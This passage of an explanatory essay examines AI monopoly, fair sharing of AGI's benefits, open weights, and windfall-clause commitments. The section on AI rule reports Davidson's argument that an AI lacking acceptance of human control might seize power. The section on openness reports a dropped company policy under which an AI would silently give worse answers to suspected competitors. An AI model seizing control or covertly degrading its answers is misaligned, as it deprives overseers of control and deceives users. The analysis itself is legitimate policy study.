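Someone who cares about total wellbeing may not be satisfied with a 1% gift. If the owner had given away nearly everything, each person would have about $10.7 million a year instead of $107,000. On the logarithmic formula, that hundredfold increase is worth another 4.6 units, as much as the first gift was worth to someone living on $3 a day. So the formula that implies the owner would lose little wellbeing by giving also implies that everybody else would gain a lot from the withheld 99%. The 1% gift brings most of the benefit only if wellbeing levels off faster than a logarithm does. That seems likely for ordinary comforts, but less so if money can buy extra centuries of life.

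Some egalitarians would also object to the inequality itself. The owner still has 99 times as much as everyone else combined, and they think that is bad even if nobody is short of anything. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this view awkwardly implies that destroying the owner's wealth would be an improvement in one respect, even if it helped nobody. Egalitarians can accept this and reply that it would still be worse overall.

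The gift also leaves everyone dependent on the owner. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. In this example, the owner could stop everyone's income tomorrow. A legal right to the money would help if some court could enforce it against the owner.

People could also lose their say in what happens. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Power, like money, seems to matter most to people who have little of it. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so a monopoly on AGI would take less power from many of them than from citizens of a democracy. But their rulers still need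 them for some things, which gives them a little influence they could lose.

### What would a fair division require?

Bostrom and colleagues don't try to choose between such views. They ask which considerations should count for more in the transition to superintelligence than they do now, whatever weight a person gives them today. For the division of benefits they propose these criteria:

- Universal benefit: everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets a share.
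- Epsilon-magnanimity: if a minute fraction of resources can satisfy an aim that few people oppose, someone satisfies it. Basic incomes are an example, and so is relief of animal suffering.
- Continuity: society stays orderly enough for people to make agreements and rely on them, and wealth and power don't become more concentrated or change hands more than necessary.

The case for sharing AGI's benefits with everyone is that everyone shares the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be in danger if a superintelligence went wrong, so fairness requires that she also benefit if it goes right. No one could compensate her afterwards if the accident killed her. This argument holds even if a company may normally keep whatever it earns.

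An owner who gives 1% to everyone meets the first two criteria but hardly meets the third, continuity. Continuity is also the easiest to dispute, because it protects people who are already rich and powerful, whereas a random reshuffle would benefit the poor on average. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, not for a few of the poor to swap places with the rich.

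They also point out that nobody yet knows who will win, which gives even selfish competitors a reason to agree to share. Consider ten equal competitors with logarithmic utility. If the winner takes 1,000 and each of the others is left with 1, each competitor's expected utility is 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.7. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each gets about 101, which gives a utility of about 4.6. All ten are much better off making the agreement beforehand, but whoever wins would then be better off breaking it.

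### People alive now and people to come

Bostrom's 2017 paper contrasts a view that gives priority to people now alive with a time-neutral view, which counts a person's wellbeing equally whenever they live. A monopoly that looks tolerable on the first view can look terrible on the second.

An owner might give everyone now alive a long and prosperous life, then fill the rest of the reachable universe with monuments to itself. On the first view, people would have nearly everything they could reasonably have hoped for, but on the second, the owner may have wasted almost everything. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that humanity could reach at least 10¹⁸ stars, which could support something like 10³⁵ human lives. If it is good to create happy lives, eight billion good ones are a negligible part of what was possible. Many people reject that assumption, and they can be time-neutral without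 regretting that possible people never exist.

The verdicts could also be reversed. An owner might let everyone now alive die in poverty and later create trillions of flourishing people. A time-neutral view that counts only total wellbeing would rank this outcome far above the monuments. Many would take that ranking as an objection to the view.

The two views also differ about delay. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the population dies each year, so if the world waited ten years for a fairer developer, roughly a tenth of the people now alive would lose their chance of a much longer life. Someone who gives priority to people now alive might prefer a selfish winner who shares medicines soon. A ten-year delay hardly matters on a time-neutral view if it makes a permanent disaster less likely.

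### Could people with different values trade?

The distant future could go well even if no single set of values wins. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "moral trade" in which people who want an ordinary pleasant society get the Milky Way, while people who want as much happiness as possible get all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups get nearly everything they want, even if one started with much less power. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could trade with an indifferent majority to have those minds treated well.

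A monopoly makes this much harder, because people who own nothing have nothing to trade. It also reduces the range of values that are represented. If one person in 1,000 holds some important moral view, a random group of ten has about a 1% chance of including anyone who holds it, while a random group of 10,000 almost certainly includes someone who does. The owners of an AI company are not a random sample, so the real odds could be better or worse.

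Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about who should control AGI in its note on world government. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding the coalition to all eight billion multiplies it by less than 100. On this reasoning, avoiding rule by a very small group matters much more for moral diversity than including everyone. Avoiding such rule matters less to people outside the coalition, who would still have no vote.

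Sharing power wouldn't guarantee a good future either. Trade works badly between groups that each want every available resource for different purposes. People could also threaten, for instance, to mistreat animals unless someone who cares about animals pays them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value on many moral views. The harm of a monopoly is therefore the difference between the future it would produce and the one that many bargaining groups would produce, and the latter may be well short of the best possible future.

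### Would rule by an AI be worse?

Many people who worry about AI would prefer a selfish human winner to an AI that escapes human control. Tom Davidson questions this preference in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he describes as a rough note.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people can still profit from them. Developers, by contrast, reward AI for being helpful, honest and harmless, and they can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a person.

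But an AI that takes over isn't an average one, since its training must have failed in some way. Davidson thinks the failure might be fairly narrow. The AI might have learned good values without learning to accept human control, and so might seize power for decent ends. A person who takes over is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. People can be vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI with strange values would probably have no wish to make anyone suffer. Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

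Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that a human dictator would be worse than an AI ruler. We know roughly what people value, including friendship, love and play, while an AI's values could turn out to be almost anything. Developers are increasingly training AI on automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than kindness, so an AI ruler might spend the future on something worthless to us. A human dictator who already had everything might behave better, because there would be less to gain from mistreating people.

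Polite behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about how an AI would act with unlimited power, since none has ever had it. How a selfish human ruler compares with an AI takeover also depends on whose interests count. The ruler would probably keep at least some people alive, whereas an AI takeover might kill everyone, which matters a great deal to anyone who gives priority to people now alive.

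The argument applies less to the imaginary company than to a dictator. Its owners got rich by selling products and keeping secrets, without having to overthrow anyone, so there is less reason to expect them to be unusually cruel. However, people who set out to build and own the world's most powerful technology may well be unusually ambitious.

### When would it be an existential catastrophe?

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential afterwards. This includes extinction, but also a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but the world can recover from it.

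By this standard, a monopoly on AGI is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and prevents most of what humanity could have achieved. Suppose the imaginary company keeps its AGI to itself for thirty years, until rivals catch up. Millions of people might die for lack of treatments it could have supplied, which would be a terrible loss but not an existential one. A permanent owner who left people free to run their own lives and settle most of space might not cause an existential catastrophe, but one who permanently reserved the reachable universe for monuments would cause one, at least on a time-neutral view.

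Lock-in is a state of affairs that those who live under it can no longer change. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, uses the term for features of the world, typically bad ones, that stay stable for centuries or longer.

Past dictatorships and monopolies have ended when rulers died, heirs quarrelled, soldiers changed sides or competitors found something better. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that several developments with extremely lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, and many of them would weaken these checks. Rulers wouldn't need loyal soldiers if AGI enforced their institutions, or heirs if they didn't age. Whoever settled space first might claim it before anyone else arrived. AGI's owners could also design new beings who shared their values, or alter their own minds so that those values never changed.

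Very long lives would also make lock-in matter more to people now alive, because they might live under a bad system themselves for thousands of years instead of leaving it to descendants they will never meet.

Lock-in would still not be certain, because owners could fall out, change their minds or fail to control settlements many light years away. Preventing concentrated power is also not always the safest course. If anyone could cheaply build a weapon capable of destroying humanity, Bostrom and colleagues would want some authority that could stop them, and a monopolist might be able to. Without such an authority, the world might suffer a different existential catastrophe.

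The techniques that could make a monopoly permanent could also make sharing permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to allow contracts that nobody can break, so an owner could irrevocably promise everyone an income and a vote. But a permanent agreement would also make any mistakes in it permanent. Forethought therefore suggests that an AGI project that might become a world government should start under temporary rules and renegotiate them after a fixed number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then, though, the project might be powerful enough to refuse.

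## Would open development prevent a monopoly?

A monopoly on AGI may be impossible to end once the monopolist is strong enough to refuse any change, so several proposals aim to prevent one. The simplest is for developers to publish their work. If anyone could build or run the same AGI, no company could charge a monopoly price for it or keep it from the rest of the world.

In his 2017 paper on this idea, Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. The current debate is more about releasing model weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run and adapt these models, but they can't learn from them exactly how to make the next one.

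### How openness tightens the race

Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. Bostrom argues that if they all published their algorithms, they would differ only in computing power and data, and more of them would end up near the front. Any one of them would then be less likely to become powerful enough to take all the benefits.

But a leader with close rivals risks losing its lead if it slows down. Suppose a developer has a working AGI and needs six more months to build and test the methods that will keep it under control. It can do that work and still be first if it has a year's lead, but with only a month's lead it will lose its place to any rival that skips the work. Having more rivals also raises the chance that at least one will skip it. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.

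Making an AGI safe might also make it perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of everyone else could use the slow system for a while, and perhaps arrange a worldwide ban on unsafe ones in that time. In a close race, it would have to give up either the safety or the lead.

More developers also make global coordination harder, so a singleton becomes less likely. Bostrom thinks the lack of one could be catastrophic. Biotechnology might one day make it cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural world and very expensive to defend against it. If more independent groups could make the microbe, it would be more likely that one of them would release it, whether by accident, in a war or for blackmail. Competing owners of digital workers would also have reason to keep copying them until each copy earned only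 enough to cover its running costs. If those workers could suffer, a country that tried to protect them would lose the business to another.

Bostrom concludes that a tighter race is bad for the control problem. On the political problem, he finds it attractive that a monopoly would be less likely, but warns that lowering the chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic". He finds the effect on existing powers ambiguous. Weighing these effects with the aim of minimising existential risk, he reaches the negative verdict on politics described earlier. He finds a close race easier to defend for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

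That verdict covers only the effects of a tighter race. Bostrom thinks that letting outsiders see what a project can do and what it plans is probably good for politics on balance, and he favours openness about safety methods. The verdict also depends on the kind of singleton one expects. Someone who thinks the most likely singleton is a dictatorship could accept every step of the argument and still prefer the open race.

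### Chips or a final idea?

If AGI takes enormous computing power, publishing the algorithms would leave developers differing mainly in how much of that power they have. Money can buy computing power, and governments can control it to some extent, so influence over AGI would follow existing wealth and state power. Bostrom notes that some people might prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory happened to succeed. People who have little wealth or power now would still have little influence.

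If the world already has enough computing power and lacks only an idea, openness could help a small group to win. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Building AGI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years finds a particular idea with probability

1 − e^(−r × n × y)

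and finds all k of them with that probability raised to the power k.

Suppose AGI needs three ideas, r is 0.001, and the work lasts ten years. A group of 10 researchers has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea, and a laboratory of 100 has a 63% chance. Each has to find all three ideas itself if research is closed, but only the last one if research is open and the other two are already public.

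| | Group of 10 | Laboratory of 100 | Laboratory's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed research, three ideas to find | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |
| Open research, one idea to find | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |

The laboratory is ten times as large as the group. It is almost 300 times as likely as the group to succeed when research is closed, but roughly ten times as likely when research is open.

Suppose there are fifty of these small groups. If research is closed, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 4%, compared with 25% for the laboratory. If research is open, the small groups have 500 of the 600 researchers, so there is a five-in-six chance that one of them gets the last idea first. If that group keeps the idea secret and has enough computing power to use it, ten people could combine it with the two ideas others published and keep the benefits of AGI for themselves.

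### Which bottleneck has mattered so far?

OpenAI's leaders changed their minds early on about how much AGI would depend on computing power. An internal email that OpenAI later published attributes the lack of AGI to a lack of "key ideas" and gives massive computing clusters "a less important role". By early 2017, according to OpenAI (2024), they had realised that AGI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a charity could raise.

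Spending has since gone beyond that. The plans Fortune reported in October 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion of capital spending this year, though not all of it is for AI. The 2025 figure was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. China has fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

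In 2017, Bostrom thought that computing power was fairly widely distributed, and that a single company was less likely to control most of it than to make a decisive breakthrough in algorithms. No company controls most of it today, but only a few companies and governments can afford very large amounts. Publishing algorithms therefore does less to make developers equal than it might have done in 2017.

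A new idea could still be decisive. If someone found a way to build AGI with a thousandth of today's computing power, a small group could afford it. But the group might have to rent its chips from one of the largest companies, and those companies could use the same idea on a far larger scale as soon as it leaked.

### Openness that can be reversed

Bostrom considers a compromise in which a project publishes everything while AGI is far off and stops when it gets close. The world would get the early benefits of openness, and the final race might not be any tighter. But a developer that is free to stop publishing hasn't made a credible promise to share AGI, and that promise is one of the main reasons to want openness.

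OpenAI planned something similar almost from its founding in late 2015. In January 2016, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". In another part of the email, quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

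OpenAI did become less open. In a 2024 essay, the British policy institute Chatham House says the company held back GPT-2 at first and later released little documentation for GPT-3 and GPT-4. By February 2023, OpenAI was saying "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". In August 2025 it partly reversed course and published the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first such release since GPT-2, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

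Other companies have also become less open. The French company Mistral began in 2023 as an open-source laboratory but kept its best model closed the following year. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released a small version of GLM-5.3 under a very permissive licence, and two days later required very large hosting companies to go through a review before offering the full version, according to the investor Tunguz.

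A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but releasing one model doesn't commit it to releasing the next. A company could publish every model for ten years and then keep its AGI to itself.

Bostrom hoped that openness might become a habit that developers would find hard to break. Rivals who expected to share in AGI's benefits even if they lost the race would then have less reason to cut corners on safety. But OpenAI's history suggests that developers easily abandon openness once secrecy becomes valuable.

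### Free weights and scarce chips

Open-weight models are already widely used. Mozilla found that in August 2026 they made up eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Businesses that choose a model through a more formal process still mostly buy closed ones. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) estimates that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which signed an industry letter supporting open weights.

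Chinese companies can give away model weights and still earn money. Scientific American reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also sells subscriptions and access to models on its own servers. That income may not always be enough to pay for the next model. DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price.

An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). That would spread many ordinary benefits, but a monopolist could still get rich from the other 5% if those requests included inventing drugs and designing the next AI.

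Publishing the weights also might not lower prices if chips are scarce, because running the model takes chips. In the earlier pricing example, an AI service cost 20 per unit to supply, and a single seller charged 60 and sold 40 units. If the developer publishes the weights, any company with chips can offer the service. With plenty of chips, competition pushes the price down to 20, and buyers gain 3,200. If the world's chips can supply only 40 units, the price stays at 60, because buyers will pay that much for all 40. Buyers then gain 800, as they did under the monopoly, and the monopolist's profit of 1,600 goes to whoever owns the chips. High prices would encourage people to make more chips, but new chip factories take years to build.

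A shortage of chips also limits how much work each owner can get done. If a company can run a million copies of an AGI and a university can run ten copies of the same system, the company has 100,000 times as much labour. Like a lead in time, this advantage matters most in work where the two would compete, such as AI research.

Mozilla reports a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure as a challenge with open models, the most common answer. But some useful AI needs very little hardware. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A single server can run a model that scores only ten points below the best model on one benchmark index.

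*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a typical open-weight release as sharing an artefact but not "the capacity to produce or contest it". That is too strong if it means outsiders gain no independence, since they can modify their copy and keep it even if the developer goes bankrupt. But they still depend on someone with far more chips to build the next model.

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) warns that publicly funded computing power wouldn't solve the problem by itself either. If the public computers could run only closed models, whoever allocated time on them would control access. People would need both the models' weights and computers to run them on.

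Open weights can also shift power from a company to a government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that the American government can run the gpt-oss models on classified networks with no relationship with OpenAI and "no usage policy to negotiate". This fits Bostrom's expectation that free software would favour those who already have wealth and power if computing power is the bottleneck. Whether this shift makes a monopoly less likely depends on how far one trusts the government.

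### Could open AGI keep the powerful in check?

In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom. They assume for the sake of argument that AGI does what its creators want, as it does for the imaginary company. They argue that a closed AGI would then give its owner unprecedented power, and no regulator could keep up. If everyone had AGI, regulators could use it to investigate companies, consumers could use it to protect themselves, and each group could keep the others in check.

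It is reasonable to hope that open development would create a balance of power where finding wrongdoing is easier than hiding it, as in auditing a company's accounts. This is less reasonable where attack is easier than defence. For example, having an AGI might not help people enough to defend themselves against a harmful microbe. Bostrom points out that a balance of power could also fail if one side made a breakthrough, or if copies of the same published system all shared the same flaw. A regulator with a hundredth of a company's chips would also start at a disadvantage.

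Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy under which the company's AI could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticises the company for assuming the decision was its to make. The essay calls for a shared research organisation with enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI, but concedes that even a well-funded one couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

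Elizabeth Seger, whose work on democratising AI distinguished access from influence, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Much of the technology industry now makes the same argument. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights create competition, which keeps AI's gains from ending up "in a few hands". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies that signed the letter, including Nvidia and Amazon and later OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

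The signatories have a stake in this. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. That doesn't make the letter wrong, but the example with 40 units would lead us to expect such support, since free weights hurt companies that sell access to models and can make chips more valuable.

### The case against publishing

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a faulty safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, according to Newsroom America.

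In 2024, Eiras and colleagues expected open models to add little to the danger of cyberattacks, partly because they saw no evidence that AI could find new security flaws. That judgement is out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its concern is hard to dismiss because open models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

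Anthropic does not want a ban on open weights. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, and American policies to slow AI development in China. Anthropic argues in its own statement that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army. Such a model would give the state a monopoly as well as a weapon, and restricting open weights elsewhere would not prevent that.

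Several writers propose deciding whether to release a model's weights based on how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let developers publish more capable models once they had shown that the models were safe, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would keep the weights of the most capable tier closed. Either plan would preserve most of the everyday benefits of open models. But AGI would probably stay closed, at least at first, so its developer would keep control of the system that could give it a monopoly.

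The record on racing doesn't fully support either side. Leading American developers have become much more secretive since 2017, yet Anthropic and OpenAI were level in October 2026. In December, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one. Secrecy has evidently not given any developer a long enough lead to take the six-month pause in Bostrom's example. The race might have been even closer if the leading developers had published everything, but we can't observe that. For now, a developer that stopped for six months would probably fall behind its closed rivals before it fell behind the open ones.

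Open weights could still make a joint pause harder. Three companies might agree to stop, and a government could enforce the agreement, but nobody could withdraw the models that people had already downloaded. However, improving those models would require further training, and training a leading model takes a great many chips. If chips stay scarce, a pause would need the agreement of relatively few organisations, however many people had last year's weights. Chip scarcity therefore weakens the objection that openness makes coordination impossible, though it also limits what openness can do against a monopoly.

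### Openness about what a company has

None of this would make the imaginary company publish its full AGI. Other developers' open models would help the people the company excludes only if those models were nearly as good as its own. A law could force the company to publish, but that would also give the AGI to attackers, and companies might invest less in research if they expected to have to give away the results.

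The company could instead disclose its system's capabilities and purpose. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an early response to Bostrom's arguments, distinguishes technical information, such as code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. It suggests publishing the code that specifies an AI's objective but not the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could check whose values the AI served. Today's models can't be separated this cleanly, because their aims come from large amounts of training data and feedback, but a company could still publish the instructions it trains a model to follow.

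Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make a government takeover more likely, because officials would know when and where to step in. Openness about code would make a takeover less likely, because there would be less for a government to seize. If a company had an AGI it wasn't selling, outsiders might benefit more from knowing about it than from free access to an older model, because governments and rivals could respond while the company's lead was still small. But one government might respond by taking the AGI and keeping its benefits for itself.

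## Can AI companies bind themselves in advance to share?

While the race to develop AGI is still open, an AI company can promise to share what it earns if it wins. The expected cost of this promise is low, because the company will probably lose.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a company that promises in 2019 to give away $488 billion a year from 2060 onward if it becomes hugely profitable that year. The company has a 1% chance of becoming that profitable, and it discounts future money by 10% a year because a payment decades away matters less to it than one due now. On those assumptions, the promise costs about $650 million in present terms, roughly 60% more than the cash given away in 2015 by Gilead, a drug company and that year's largest corporate donor.

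If the company is five years from those profits and has an even chance of earning them, the same promise costs about $1.4 trillion by the same method, and few boards would sign it.

An early promise to share is easy to make because the company doesn't expect to have to keep it. If it does develop AGI first, it will have far more to gain from breaking its word, and perhaps more power to do so. The value of the promise therefore depends on who could cancel it, who could enforce it, and who would receive the money.

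### From a principle to a contract

The idea comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which proposes a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought researchers and companies could adopt the principle voluntarily at first and governments could write it into law later. A company might act on it by adopting a windfall clause. Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole would get the rest.

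O'Keefe and colleagues worked out how a company could commit to sharing by contract. They define a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of world output. They use a share of world output because a sum that looks extraordinary today might be modest in a much larger economy. Their illustrative schedule for sharing profits works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket.

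| Yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made a pre-tax profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), would owe nothing on the first $268 billion. It would owe 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is the $488 billion in the example above, or a little under 10% of its profit.

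Divided equally among eight billion people, that would be about $60 each. If the money went only to the 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would cover more than half the cost of giving each of them another $3 a day.

O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket, which raises little money, because a company that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. They also wanted the organisation that spends the money to get some practice while the stakes are low. At the time of their report, only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to reach that bracket. Apple's 2018 profits, at about 0.06% of world output, fell short.

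At the other extreme, a company whose profits equalled half of world output would owe about 44% of them. Its owners would still have more than a quarter of world output, before tax.

### Can directors give away that much?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to act in the company's interests. A shareholder might object that giving away hundreds of billions of dollars goes against those interests.

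Delaware courts usually defer to directors on business decisions, including gifts that might earn the company goodwill. But they also expect gifts to be reasonable, and they look for guidance to the tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues found one Delaware case on the size of a gift. The parties disagreed about whether a donation to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or as much as 17%, and the court accepted the donation as reasonable without settling which figure was right.

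A company with very large windfall profits would owe more than 10% of them, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The grant was probably reasonable at the time, even though the pay looks absurd in hindsight.

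This seems a good argument for a company that signs early. It gets weaker as AGI approaches because the expected cost rises. A company that waits may face a legal obstacle as well as a financial one, because a shareholder might have a real case against a $1.4 trillion promise.

### Ways out of the contract

Under the proposal, a company signs its contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. If the company doesn't pay, the distributor could sue.

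O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a company might try to avoid paying:

- It could move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. The contract can prevent this by counting the profits of the whole group.
- It could pay the money out to shareholders first. If the contract is legally binding, what the company owes under it is a debt, and the law doesn't let a company pay dividends out of money it needs for its debts.
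- It could sell its AGI to a company that hadn't signed. But the sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AGI was worth to the seller.

These answers are fairly convincing, though O'Keefe and colleagues expect that other loopholes remain. A company could fall into one of them without acting in bad faith, because the clause applies to profits and a fast-growing company may not report any. If the imaginary company spent everything it earned on chips and data centres, it could come to dominate the world economy without ever owing anything under the clause.

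The clause also would not cover gains that never appear in the company's accounts, so the owners would owe nothing if they used AGI to lengthen their own lives or win political influence.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: basing the payments on the company's market value, which directors can't easily hold down without upsetting their shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it had made none. They also mention that it could pay in shares instead.

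The contract could also be cancelled, because the parties to a contract can usually change it if they both agree. A distributor whose leaders were friendly with the company could release it from its commitment. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to answer to people outside the company, perhaps through elections, outside reviews, or a right for individuals to challenge its decisions in court. But to encourage companies to sign, they would also consider giving them some influence over how the distributor spends the money. That influence would weaken the contract's restraint on the companies.

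Finally, the clause works only if a government is strong enough to enforce a court's judgment against the company and willing to do so on behalf of people who mostly live abroad. A government that taxes the company heavily, or relies on its AGI for defence, might prefer not to act.

### Why would a company sign?

A company might sign to please its customers and staff. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one, which would matter in an industry that competes hard for researchers. Signing might also deter the company's own government from nationalising it, since other countries would object if the company had promised to pay their citizens. If one company did grow that rich, governments might tax or seize its profits anyway, in which case the clause would cost less than it appears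 to.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the race to build transformative AI gives companies a further reason to join a windfall clause. It adds the clause to a mathematical model in which companies compete to build the technology and feel pressure to deploy it before it is safe, then works out when they would choose to join.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how giving money away could make a race safer. Two equally good companies are competing for an AGI worth 100 to the winner. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 50. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival wins 75% of the time. But a winner that has cut corners has a one-in-five chance of causing an accident, which destroys the prize and costs each company 60. The reckless company can therefore expect

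0.75 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.75 × 0.2 × 60 = 51

That is slightly better than 50, so it cuts corners. The rival reasons the same way, and when both cut corners, each can expect only 28.

Now suppose both have promised to give away 20% of the prize, so that winning is worth 80. Two careful companies can expect 40 each. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival can expect

0.75 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.75 × 0.2 × 60 = 39

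A company no longer gains by cutting corners if its rival is careful, because the promise has reduced the prize but not the loss from an accident. Both companies are also better off, with 40 instead of 28, even though each would give away a fifth of its winnings. But each still has to trust the other, because a company that expects its rival to cut corners does better by cutting them too.

Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. Companies also rarely want to withdraw after they learn how capable their rivals are, which is encouraging because a company that discovers it is ahead might seem to have the most reason to leave.

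These results come from a model, though, and real directors may weigh the risk of an accident less carefully than the companies in it do. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the companies must also find one another's promises credible. A company that has won also faces a different choice from one that has only learned it is ahead. In the example, the winner has 80 if it keeps its promise and 100 if it breaks it, and keeping the promise can no longer make the race safer because the race is over.

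### Does the money come too late?

The full rates apply only once a company earns more than 1% of world output. By then it may already have the political influence that people hoped to prevent it from gaining.

The threshold is very high. With world output at $268 trillion, a developer that earned $1.1 trillion a year, as in the earlier example of an innovator's usual share, would owe only about $8 billion, or less than 1% of its profit. The richest company in history could therefore give away a smaller share of its profits than the leading American companies in an informal "5 percent club" did in the 1960s and 1970s, when they gave away 5% of their pre-tax earnings.

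O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for one unlikely scenario and support taxes and other public measures for other scenarios. They also argue that some of the benefits come before any windfall. People who know they will share in one may worry less about AI, and governments and companies can discuss how to divide the gains before anyone becomes much richer than everyone else. They say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

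The reply is fair about money, since a late payment still feeds people, but it does little to address the concern about power. A lower threshold would help with both, but it would also make the promise more expensive, and its low cost was the main reason to expect anyone to sign.

No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it, but two have made similar promises.

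### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a charity. In 2019 it set up a company under the charity's control to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the caps would go to the charity. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent and noted that it has an advantage over their own schedule because it deals directly with a few lucky shareholders becoming extremely rich.

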